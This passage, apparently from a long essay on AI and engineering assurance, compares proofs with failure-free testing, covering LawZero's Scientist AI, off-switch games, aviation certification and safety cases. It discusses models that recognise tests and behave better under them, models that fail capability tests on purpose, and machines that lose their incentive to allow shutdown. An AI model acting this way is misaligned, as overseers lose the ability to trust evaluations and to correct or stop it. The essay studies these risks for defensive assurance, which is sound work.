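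This can happen even if the Predictor is honest and its errors have no pattern, because the agent's search finds those errors. So the argument that danger requires many coordinated errors inside the Predictor doesn't rule out danger from a persistent agent. The scaffold could limit the number of attempts or treat repeated attempts as a warning, but those measures would need their own tests.

Bengio told Wiblin that he had also extended the mathematics to agents. The Predictor could estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and an agent could choose actions based on those estimates. The July paper leaves agents to future work. Like a planner that relies on a learned world model, such an agent would favour actions that the Predictor rates too highly, so a proof for the agentic version would need to account for this selection effect.

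### Tests and experiments so far

The proposed tests of the relabelling compare sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim. Testers can also check whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks and having red teams search for dangerous ones with about the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it. If testers examined 10,000 randomly chosen networks and found no dangerous ones, the true fraction could still be about 0.03%, which is far larger than 10^−20,000. Trained networks are also the wrong sample, because R_shell is about random networks that happen to have the same loss. A dangerous network might also behave well because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues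 agree that certification would take either a structural argument or a reliable way to sample networks from each band.

No experiment with a trained Predictor seems to be public yet. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed none, although it also omitted the July paper. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the system. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

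Experiments on ordinary language models bear on some of the assumptions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models' probabilities fit together as a Scientist AI's should. One question was whether a factory would close, given reports from several sources. The correct probability that one of these sources was careful was 25.8%. The factory had an 11.4% chance of closing if it was, and 37.4% if it wasn't, so the overall chance was

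> 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%.

A consistent model's direct answer should equal the figure calculated in this way from its other answers. These two figures differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging several answers would not remove them.

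In every model, the average error of the inconsistent answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the consistent ones, so a guardrail could use inconsistency as a reason to withhold an answer without knowing the right one. But a predictor that gave consistent answers but underestimated every harm would pass this test.

The evidence on relabelling is less encouraging. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) discusses models that learned to treat the main claims in their fine-tuning documents as true, even though the documents were marked as fictional. The proposed remedy is a separate module that edits the training updates. In one test where every question concerned a planted claim, the resulting model cited the claim's source in 79% of the answers in which it resisted the claim. It never mentioned the source when answering neutral questions.

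These were existing models with some extra training, whereas LawZero would train its Predictor from scratch on labelled text. A comment on *Negation neglect*, which discusses the same effect, suggests this difference may matter, because models do learn surprising but true events during their original training. LawZero could test this with fairly little compute by training two small models from scratch, one on labelled text and one on ordinary text, with the same false claims in both.

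### The earlier bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper by Bengio, Michael Cohen and five colleagues published at the UAI conference in 2025, addresses how a guardrail should treat uncertainty. Several theories about the world may fit the data but differ on whether an action is safe. A cautious guardrail can use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of averaging them.

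Suppose a cleaning robot proposes mixing two liquids. Under one theory, which has a posterior probability of 98%, the risk of poisonous gas is 0.1%. Under another, which has a probability of 2%, the risk is 60%. A careless designer might accept the average risk of about 1.3%, but the cautious guardrail uses 60% and blocks the action.

The guarantee rests on a fact about Bayesian updating, which holds if one of the theories really does describe how the data arise. Let w be the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. So if w is 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always keeps a posterior of 0.5% or more. In simplified form, the bound is then:

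> With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is no higher than the highest risk given by any theory whose posterior probability is at least δ × w.

The true theory has to be among those considered. If a supplier has mislabelled one of the bottles and no theory allows for that, both of the robot's estimates may be far too low. A theory that starts with zero probability also stays there, whatever the evidence. Considering more theories helps, but it also makes it more likely that some plausible theory predicts disaster, so the guardrail will block useful actions more often.

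The July 2026 paper also assumes that a correct model is among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption by allowing any model that somebody could write as a computer program. That covers every known scientific theory in principle, but a real system can examine only a tiny fraction of all programs.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

A Scientist AI is supposed to have no preferences about the world. In an assistance game, a machine instead tries to satisfy a person's preferences. It doesn't know exactly what they are, but learns about them from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to study when a machine has a reason to let somebody switch it off.

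The machine has a plan whose value to the person is U, and U may be negative. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This can't be worse than the other two choices:

> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

For example, if U is +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a separate rule about obedience.

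The result depends on the person's judgment and the machine's uncertainty. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, so it beats acting only if p is below 40%. If the machine becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, that threshold falls to 1%. A machine that learns a lot about someone's preferences may therefore lose most of its reason to defer to them.

Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if its model of human preferences is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. Carey constructed small scenarios in which a programmer's mistake removes this incentive.

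A hypothetical office robot shows how this can happen. Its designers assume that every owner wants either a tidy room or a quick job, and they forget that some owners want to keep their old papers. The robot is about to shred a pile of letters, which would satisfy both preferences it knows about. When the owner tells it to stop, neither preference can explain the order, so the robot concludes that the owner has made a mistake. Repeating the order doesn't help, because the robot is uncertain only about which of the two preferences the owner has, and it assigns zero probability to the owner wanting to keep the papers.

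The natural response is to give the machine a much broader range of possible preferences, including some that its designers can't describe. This makes the failure Carey described less likely, but designers can't easily show that the range is broad enough. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and three colleagues had already studied robots with wrong models of people. They looked for ways a robot could detect the error, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

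Later work found that even a correct model of preferences may not be enough to ensure that a machine lets its owner stop it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues considered a machine and a person who know different things. If the machine knows that a program is safe but the program looks dangerous to its owner, the machine can serve the owner best by running it without giving the owner a chance to intervene, even if the owner is perfectly rational. That may be sensible when the machine is right, but an outside observer could not tell it apart from a machine that is wrong and refuses to stop.

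Carey wanted shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, and he discussed why this is hard. Testers can check such a module by giving the machine a model of its user that leaves out the user's real preference, and then ordering it to stop.

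## How much failure-free operation adds to a proof

Suppose testers order a machine to stop 100 times and it obeys every time. How likely is it to disobey the next order? Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, and assume that the trials are independent of one another and resemble real use. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives

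> e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If p were higher than 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. For the machine that obeyed 100 orders, the limit is 3%. A single failure during the trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Even enormous trials support only fairly modest claims. AWS's new authorization engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ live decisions, which puts its rate of disagreement below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At a billion decisions a second, that could still mean one disagreement roughly every four days.

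### A billion hours without a failure

US aviation guidance says that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to turn this requirement into a failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, then dividing an allowance of one failure in 10⁷ hours equally among these 100 kinds of failure allows each kind one in 10⁹ hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a thousand.

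Two papers drew the same conclusion for critical software in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. If ten copies ran at once and failed at that rate, the expected time to the first failure would be 114,000 years. They also looked for ways to shorten the test.

One approach was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

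Another approach was to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system.

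Faster testing helps if real demands are rare. If a system gets one input a day in use and testers can try ten a second, the 114,000 years shrink to a little over one year, even with a single copy. A flight-control computer already gets ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing at that rate saves no time.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who wrote the other 1993 paper, looked back at it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed at most one failure in 10⁷ demands (occasions on which the system has to act), and its proposed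 successor at most one in 10⁹.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

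By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. These data are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads they use. They can't establish a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in 10⁹ hours, a standard nobody applies to cars.

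### Why this favours arguments from design

If a computer has to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours and testing can't show that it meets this requirement, any justified confidence must come from knowing how it was built. This is the strongest argument for safety by construction. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs, so good evidence that it has no faults is equally good evidence that it will run for one hour or a billion hours without failing.

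In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss the fear that a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. The reply that its core doesn't hold enough fissile material is much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is improbable. Likewise, they consider a proof that critical defects are absent stronger in principle than statistical testing, because the proof covers all conditions, although doubts about its assumptions still have to be addressed.

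However, the limits of testing don't show that arguments from design succeed. Butler and Finelli accepted that no experiment could show that formal verification produces software this reliable either. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that very low accident probabilities from expensive analyses are often wrong.

The best evidence comes from aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to bad requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. But manufacturers achieved this record mainly through code reviews, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. This record is therefore stronger evidence for slow, expensive, careful construction in general than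 for proofs.

### A simple channel behind a complex one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine a tested system with one that may have no faults. They started from the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim the software was flawless. Its requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

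Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Then

> P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

p_B is the probability that channel B has a flaw, not the rate at which B fails. Once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B has a flaw, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because a difficult demand may cause both to fail.

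In practice assessors know neither number exactly. If they see A fail in a test, they may start to suspect that both design teams misunderstood the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults the channels share, and assume that the system then fails for certain:

> P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A few thousand realistic tests can support the figure for A. For B, the assessors need to be 99% confident that it is perfect, and a proof can contribute to that.

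Half of this limit comes from C. If P_A and P_B both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a shared fault of this kind. Two of its engines ran out of fuel while there was plenty in other tanks. The healthier of two computers was supposed to control the fuel pumps, but the one selected as healthier could not transmit its commands. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its output only if both control computers had failed, so mistakenly treating the selected computer as healthy disabled both the pumps and the alarm.

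Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple, highly assured guards for AI systems, since random tests and red-teaming give very low confidence in the AI itself. If nobody can put a limit on how often the AI fails, P_A in the formula has to be 1, and the total rises to about C + P_B, or 1% with the figures above. A guard with a 99% chance of being perfect is therefore an excellent backup for a system that fails once in 1,000 demands, but a poor sole defence.

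### Conservative Bayesian inference

Failure-free tests also increase confidence in a system that may already be perfect. To calculate by how much, an assessor needs a prior, which states how likely the system was to be perfect before the tests and, in case it isn't, how likely each possible failure rate was. Nobody is good at estimating the probabilities of the failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to judge probabilities because they soon find out whether they were right, whereas software assessors rarely get this feedback. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only the chance of perfection and assumes the worst about how likely the failure rates are.

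Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system is perfect, and it then handles 1,000 demands without failing. If a faulty version would fail every time, the first test would have exposed it. If it would fail once in a billion demands, it would pass, but the fault would hardly matter. The worst case lies between these, at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. A system that bad still has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, since 0.999^1,000 is 0.37. After the clean run:

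> chance that the system is faulty = 0.1 × 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 3.9%
>
> chance of failure on the next demand = 3.9% × 1/1,000 ≈ 4 in 100,000.

The prior makes a large difference to the result.

| Confidence in perfection before testing | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
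| 99% | 3.7 in 1,000,000 |

For high confidence, the worst case is roughly 0.37 × (doubt / number of tests). Cutting the doubt from 10% to 1% therefore lowers the worst case about as much as running ten times as many tests. With no belief in perfection, the method gives no useful limit, because the worst prior would put all its weight on one high failure rate, and no number of failure-free tests could change that.

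A prior that looks cautious can lead to overly optimistic predictions. An assessor might assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1, for an average of 50%. If the assessor is also 90% confident that the system is perfect, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance of failure on the next demand to about 1 in 9 million, some 350 times lower than the worst case. Nearly all the failure rates in that prior are so high that the tests would have exposed them, so after a clean run the system seems almost certain to be perfect. Muhammad (2025) has since derived worst-case predictions for other sets of possible priors.

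Over a long life, the chance of having no failures never drops below the chance that the system is perfect. If p is that chance and q is the failure rate of a faulty version, the chance of surviving n demands is

> p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) use this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve an airliner after about 1,000 test flights, even though the type may eventually make 10⁸ or more. Regulators can build confidence in stages. With a prior of 90%, 1,000 clean test flights give a worst-case chance of about 93% that the next 10,000 flights will also be failure-free. If they are, the longer record raises the worst-case chance to 96% for the next 20,000, and so on as the fleet grows.

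A failure caused by a design fault ends this process, because it reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this appropriate. Engineers who find such a fault normally withdraw the system and repair it, and the repaired version needs a new prior.

### What could justify a prior of 90%

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence that a product has no faults. An organisation may have used the same process on similar products that turned out to have none, or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch. In the first case, if all s earlier products had no faults, the usual calculation for someone with no other information gives a chance of (s + 1) / (s + 2) that the next one will have none either. Eight fault-free products in a row would justify 90%, and 98 would justify 99%.

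Counting fault-free products is hard because nobody can be certain that an old product has no faults, only that it ran for years without showing one. Strigini and Povyakalo handle this by replacing perfection with a failure rate close to zero. The next product also has to resemble the earlier ones for the count to apply to it, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The studies of CompCert and of the three distributed systems begin to supply such figures, but they cover only a few projects.

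Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, whatever the written specification says, so a proof is not enough to establish it. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the specification is right, 98% sure that the unproved surroundings work if the specification is right, and 99.9% sure that the proof is sound. Multiplying these gives 93% confidence in perfection. A flawless proof checker would add a tenth of a percentage point, while removing the doubt about the specification would add nearly five points. These percentages are invented, but the failures in aviation and at the verification boundary suggest that the specification is often the largest source of doubt and the proof the smallest.

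Littlewood and Rushby thought a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 was credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but admitted that nobody had experience assessing such numbers. Their figure of 1 in 100 is therefore reasonable for a small shutdown system but very optimistic for a large library.

### When the count misleads

This arithmetic holds only if the tests occur with the same frequencies as the demands in real use. The inertial software's good record on Ariane 4 was not evidence of how it would behave on Ariane 5's trajectory. Cedar's millions of generated inputs are excellent for finding bugs, but the 3/n rule can't turn them into a failure rate for users, because a generator chose them. Reactor demonstrations are valuable for more than the number of successes. EBR-II's 19 loss-of-flow tests were convincing because the temperatures matched the predictions,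 while the count alone would only show a failure rate below about 15%.

The tests also have to be independent. A thousand tests that are slight variations on ten situations may be worth little more than ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses an assessor who isn't sure about this. A very long clean run can then eventually reduce the assessor's confidence, because it also fits the theory that the tests keep repeating one result. This doesn't happen if the system may be perfect. In the worst case considered there, confidence levels off at about

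> θ / (θ + φ),

where θ is the prior chance of perfection and φ is the prior doubt about independence. If θ is 50% and φ is 5%, that is 91%, however many more tests the system passes.

Strictly speaking, changing the software resets the count of failure-free operation to zero. This is a problem for cars and AI models because their developers update them often, so most of the recorded miles or conversations come from earlier versions. A machine-checked proof has an advantage because engineers can rerun it on the new code, and it will fail if the change has broken the property.

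The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when a program faces an attacker. If the program fails on one input in 10¹², ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. The faulty signature check in libcrux would have passed any number of tests with honest signatures. Proofs are better evidence against attacks, because a proof that covers every input also covers the ones an attacker would choose.

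AI models add a problem that a reactor or a compiler doesn't have, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of them. It will misbehave in only 1 test in 2,000, so it has a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. The 3/n rule would then put its failure rate below 0.3%, less than a third of the true figure. If r is the share of tests that the model recognises, the correct limit is

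> 3 / (n × (1 − r)),

which is 6% in this example. When r reaches 1, clean tests reveal nothing about how the model behaves in use.

Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have repeatedly found that leading models can distinguish many tests from real use much better than chance. Some models have remarked in their written reasoning that a situation looked like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed their internal signs of this recognition. Nobody has reliably measured r, which probably varies with the model and the kind of test. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so testers can't just count the remarks and discard those trials.

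## Which checks each kind of claim still needs

Neither a long run of passed tests nor a proof is enough by itself, so regulators have to decide which tests a company may skip once it has a proof. Aviation has unusually detailed rules for this.

### Proofs in place of tests on aircraft

Makers of airliner software normally get approval by following the DO-178C standard, which came out in late 2011. Engineers break high-level requirements for the software down into low-level requirements, which specify what each function must do. Programmers write source code from these, and a compiler turns it into the code that runs on the aircraft. Reviewers compare each stage with the one before it. Testers then run the finished code against both levels of requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs.

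Verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development, according to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*. Under the previous (1992) version of the standard, a company that wanted to replace tests with proofs had to persuade the authorities case by case. Airbus apparently did not find this easy on the A380, according to Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*. The DO-333 supplement now sets general conditions. The proof method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it may not. If engineers prove something about a simplified model, the simplification must also be conservative, so that whatever is true of the model is true of the software.

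Joyce gives the example of a controller that turns electrical power on after input x and off after input z, but a third input, y, can also turn it on. A model that just leaves out y would support a proof that the power stays off from z until the next x, which is false and could kill an electrician who relied on it. A conservative model can also leave out y, but it has to allow the power to come on at any time.

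Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run. If no test reaches some part, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. This measure makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces it with four checks:

1. Every requirement has a proof, and somebody has justified every assumption in it.
2. The requirements specify an output for every possible input, and the input conditions for every output.
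3. Each output depends only on the inputs it is supposed to depend on.
4. The program contains no code that serves no requirement. People have to check this by review or some other non-formal analysis.

The first check would have required someone to justify the range that Ariane's engineers assumed for the horizontal bias. The second check is weaker than it sounds, because the boiler controller's requirements could specify what the heater does at every temperature and still omit the pressure in the tank. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

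### Which tests Airbus dropped

Airbus has used unit proof since 2002. A unit test runs one function on chosen inputs, while a unit proof shows that the function meets its low-level requirements for every input they allow. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes a real function that checks whether a data transfer has finished. It must read a hardware status register exactly once, then return "busy" if one bit is set, "error" if that bit is clear but another is set, and "OK" otherwise. The engineer writes these rules in a formal language, a programmer writes the function in C, and a tool proves that the function follows the rules.

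On parts of the A380, A400M and A350 software, these proofs replaced unit tests of both normal and abnormal inputs. In a newer process, Airbus also stopped manually reviewing the proved source code against its low-level requirements. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (slides by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for three new products. Of their 3,315 C functions, 98.5% had unit proofs and the other 50 or so had unit tests. Airbus also uses unit tests for assembly code, and the products had 230 assembly routines. Only 75 functions needed a person to help finish a proof.

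Airbus kept the integration tests, which run the assembled software against high-level requirements that are still written in ordinary language. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that unit proofs miss mistakes where one function is written with a wrong assumption about what another does for it. Each function can meet its own requirements while the two together give wrong results. The tests also cover timing, and running them on the real computer reveals hardware faults, which matters because Airbus often develops the hardware and software for a new aircraft at the same time.

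When a proof covers only source code, the compiler must also be checked. Airbus engineers originally analysed the compiled code, and their newer process uses CompCert, a formally verified compiler. The proof tool also needs approval, so its users run it on representative cases with known answers. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that such tools had rarely been through approval.

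In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, published the year before DO-333, Brown, Delseny and colleagues expected that testing the finished code would always remain mandatory. They also noted that a proof can sometimes settle requirements that testing can't, such as that a program must never enter a certain state.

The Airbus slides mention that developers sometimes wrote the code before the formal requirements. This weakens the proofs because a developer may copy a mistake from the code into the requirements, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake.

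### Security certificates with proofs and attackers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The current edition (2022) has seven assurance levels. Level 5 requires a partly formal description of the design. Level 6 adds a formal model of selected security rules, and level 7 adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design.

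The testing requirements become stricter too. Up to level 6, independent evaluators confirm a sample of the developer's test results, but at level 7 they confirm all of them. Evaluators also look for vulnerabilities themselves. The product has to withstand attackers with slightly more than basic abilities at level 4, and the most capable category of attackers at levels 6 and 7.

Testing is still necessary alongside proofs. The standard requires more of both at level 7, its most formal level, because that level is for "extremely high-risk situations", where a remaining mistake would do the most harm. Unlike DO-333, the standard also assumes that somebody is trying to break the product, and a formal model of the product's security rules doesn't cover every method an attacker might use.

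When two certified products are combined, their separate certificates don't cover how they interact, so evaluators have to test the interface and analyse the combination for vulnerabilities. Bug hunters also found most of the errors in verified software at interfaces.

### Joining proofs and tests in a safety case

A safety case records how different kinds of evidence together support a claim. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. The main claim might be "this boiler will not burst in an ordinary home". An argument divides it into smaller claims, such as that the water cannot overheat and that the pressure cannot get too high, and explains why these are enough to support the main claim. The evidence might include the controller's proof, tests of the relay and a pressure test of the tank.

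A good case also records reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters. An installer might point out that the expansion pipe could be blocked. The maker can respond by adding and testing a relief valve, or by narrowing the claim to boilers with a clear pipe. The record keeps both the doubt and the response, so a later engineer who wants to save money on the valve can see why it is there.

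Writing a safety case doesn't make a system safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although a safety case for that type of aircraft had recently been completed. An official review later found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. More than 40% of the hazards in the safety case had been left open.

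Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outline safety cases for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of this work uses the term without following enough of the method. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, engineers start the safety case before they design the system, include the decisions that reduced each hazard, and keep revising the case until the system goes out of service.

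Feakins and colleagues also criticise an outline case for going directly from evidence to a claim of no novel cyberattack risk, without an argument connecting them. The argument is necessary because a model may fail a hacking test on purpose or because the testers gave it poor tools, and the failure supports the claim only if the model lacks the ability.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases make companies reason worse, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Judging by the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, Greenblatt's worry seems justified when the people writing the case have already decided on its conclusion. Having outsiders add doubts, and publishing the doubts that remain, would help.

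AI companies also update their models too often for people to rewrite a long document each time. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each proof or test result as a machine-readable record tied to one exact version of a model. The release software would then block any version whose records are missing or whose scores are too low. A prototype did this for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

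The rules for combining records need as much scrutiny as the records. Zhao suggests that if two models vote, and they classify 80% and 60% of attacked images correctly, a conservative score for the pair is the lower one, 60%. But if the pair is right only when both models are, and they fail on different images, its score is 100 − 20 − 40 = 40%, and automating the rule would repeat this error in every release.

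### When several safeguards fail together

"Defence in depth", a principle from nuclear engineering, also relies on combining several safeguards, which must be independent so that one still works if another fails. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention it in their safety documents. According to the science-journalism site Foom, Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and a colleague conclude in a preprint that the usual AI safety methods are not independent and all tend to fail at once in some situations that are fairly easy to foresee.

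A model that recognises tests could pass its evaluations, and training that relies on the same tests would have no failures to correct. A monitor built from a copy of the model might share its blind spots.

Shared failures can let many more attacks through a set of safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of attacks defeat all three for the same reason, and the rest of their failures are independent, about 2.05% get through, which is roughly 20 times as many. Testing each safeguard separately gives a 10% miss rate in both cases, so testers have to run the same attacks against all three and count how many get past every one.

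### The checks for each part of a claim

The table sets out a check for each part of a safety-by-construction claim.

| Part of the claim | Question to ask | Check that answers it | Who should do it | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Could the system meet its specification and still do the harm? | Compare it with past accidents, damaged versions of the program and statements that should follow from it | People who know the work the system does, including outsiders | A harmful case that the specification allows |
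| Assumptions | Is each one true where the system will run? | Measure each quantity in the worst expected conditions | Engineers with access to the site and hardware | A measurement outside the assumed range |
| Proof | Does the theorem follow, and from which axioms? | Rerun the whole proof on independent checkers, and submit a false statement as well | Anyone with the files | A rejected step, an unexplained axiom or an accepted falsehood |
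| Boundary | Can anything bypass the proved part or change its results? | List every route, fuzz the unproved code and run the complete system | Testers who did not write it | A route around the proved part, or a wrong final result |
| Attacker | What can an attacker do that the threat model leaves out? | Red-team the system with full knowledge of the design | An independent team whose pay does not depend on the result | Any attack that causes the harm, even one outside the threat model |
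| Behaviour over time | Is the claim still true after updates, wear and new uses? | Rerun proofs after each change and monitor the assumptions | The operator, with records open to a regulator | An assumption that fails in use, or a change without a new proof |

Independence matters most for the specification and the attacker, because a company can easily overlook problems there that it would prefer not to find. The proof is where it matters least, since a sound checker returns the same result whoever runs it.

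The claim that a reactor cools itself rests on a calculation instead of a proof. Engineers can check it by predicting the result of a cooling test and then running the test. The US reactor rule 10 CFR 50.43(e) likewise requires data to check the models behind such calculations. For the claim that an AI has no dangerous goals, the assumptions are the hardest part to check, because nobody can yet measure the quantities that LawZero's theorem depends on.

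### A payment agent with a £500 limit

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for small firms. A language model reads each invoice and sends a payment request to a gateway, a small separate program that makes the payment. The company has proved that the gateway rejects every request above £500. It advertises the agent as "proved unable to send more than £500" and tells buyers that no outside evaluation is necessary.

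The theorem limits each request, but a buyer probably cares about the total. Forty payments of £500 add up to £20,000, and each meets the specification. An accountant would notice this quickly. The company could prove a daily limit instead, but that proof might assume only one copy of the gateway is running. Suppose the daily limit is £500 and the firm has already spent £300. If two copies each approve £200 at the same moment, the total reaches £700. Testers can look for this by sending many requests at once.

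An outsider should rerun the proof, which is quick, and then change the limit in the code to £600 and confirm that the proof fails, because a build that accepts the altered code isn't checking the limit.

The boundary between the agent and the bank needs more checking. Suppose the gateway stores its £500 limit as 50,000 pence, but the bank's software reads the amounts it receives as pounds. The gateway could then allow a payment of £50,000. Paying £1 into a test account would expose the mistake, since £100 would arrive. Testers should also check whether the agent can bypass the gateway, for example through a browser that is already logged in to the bank.

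An attacker can steal money without exceeding the limit by sending a forged invoice for £480 with their own account number, then another the next day. The red team should therefore try to steal as much as possible in a week, by any method. After release, the operator can compare the bank statement with the gateway's log every day. A debit missing from the log means money left by another route.

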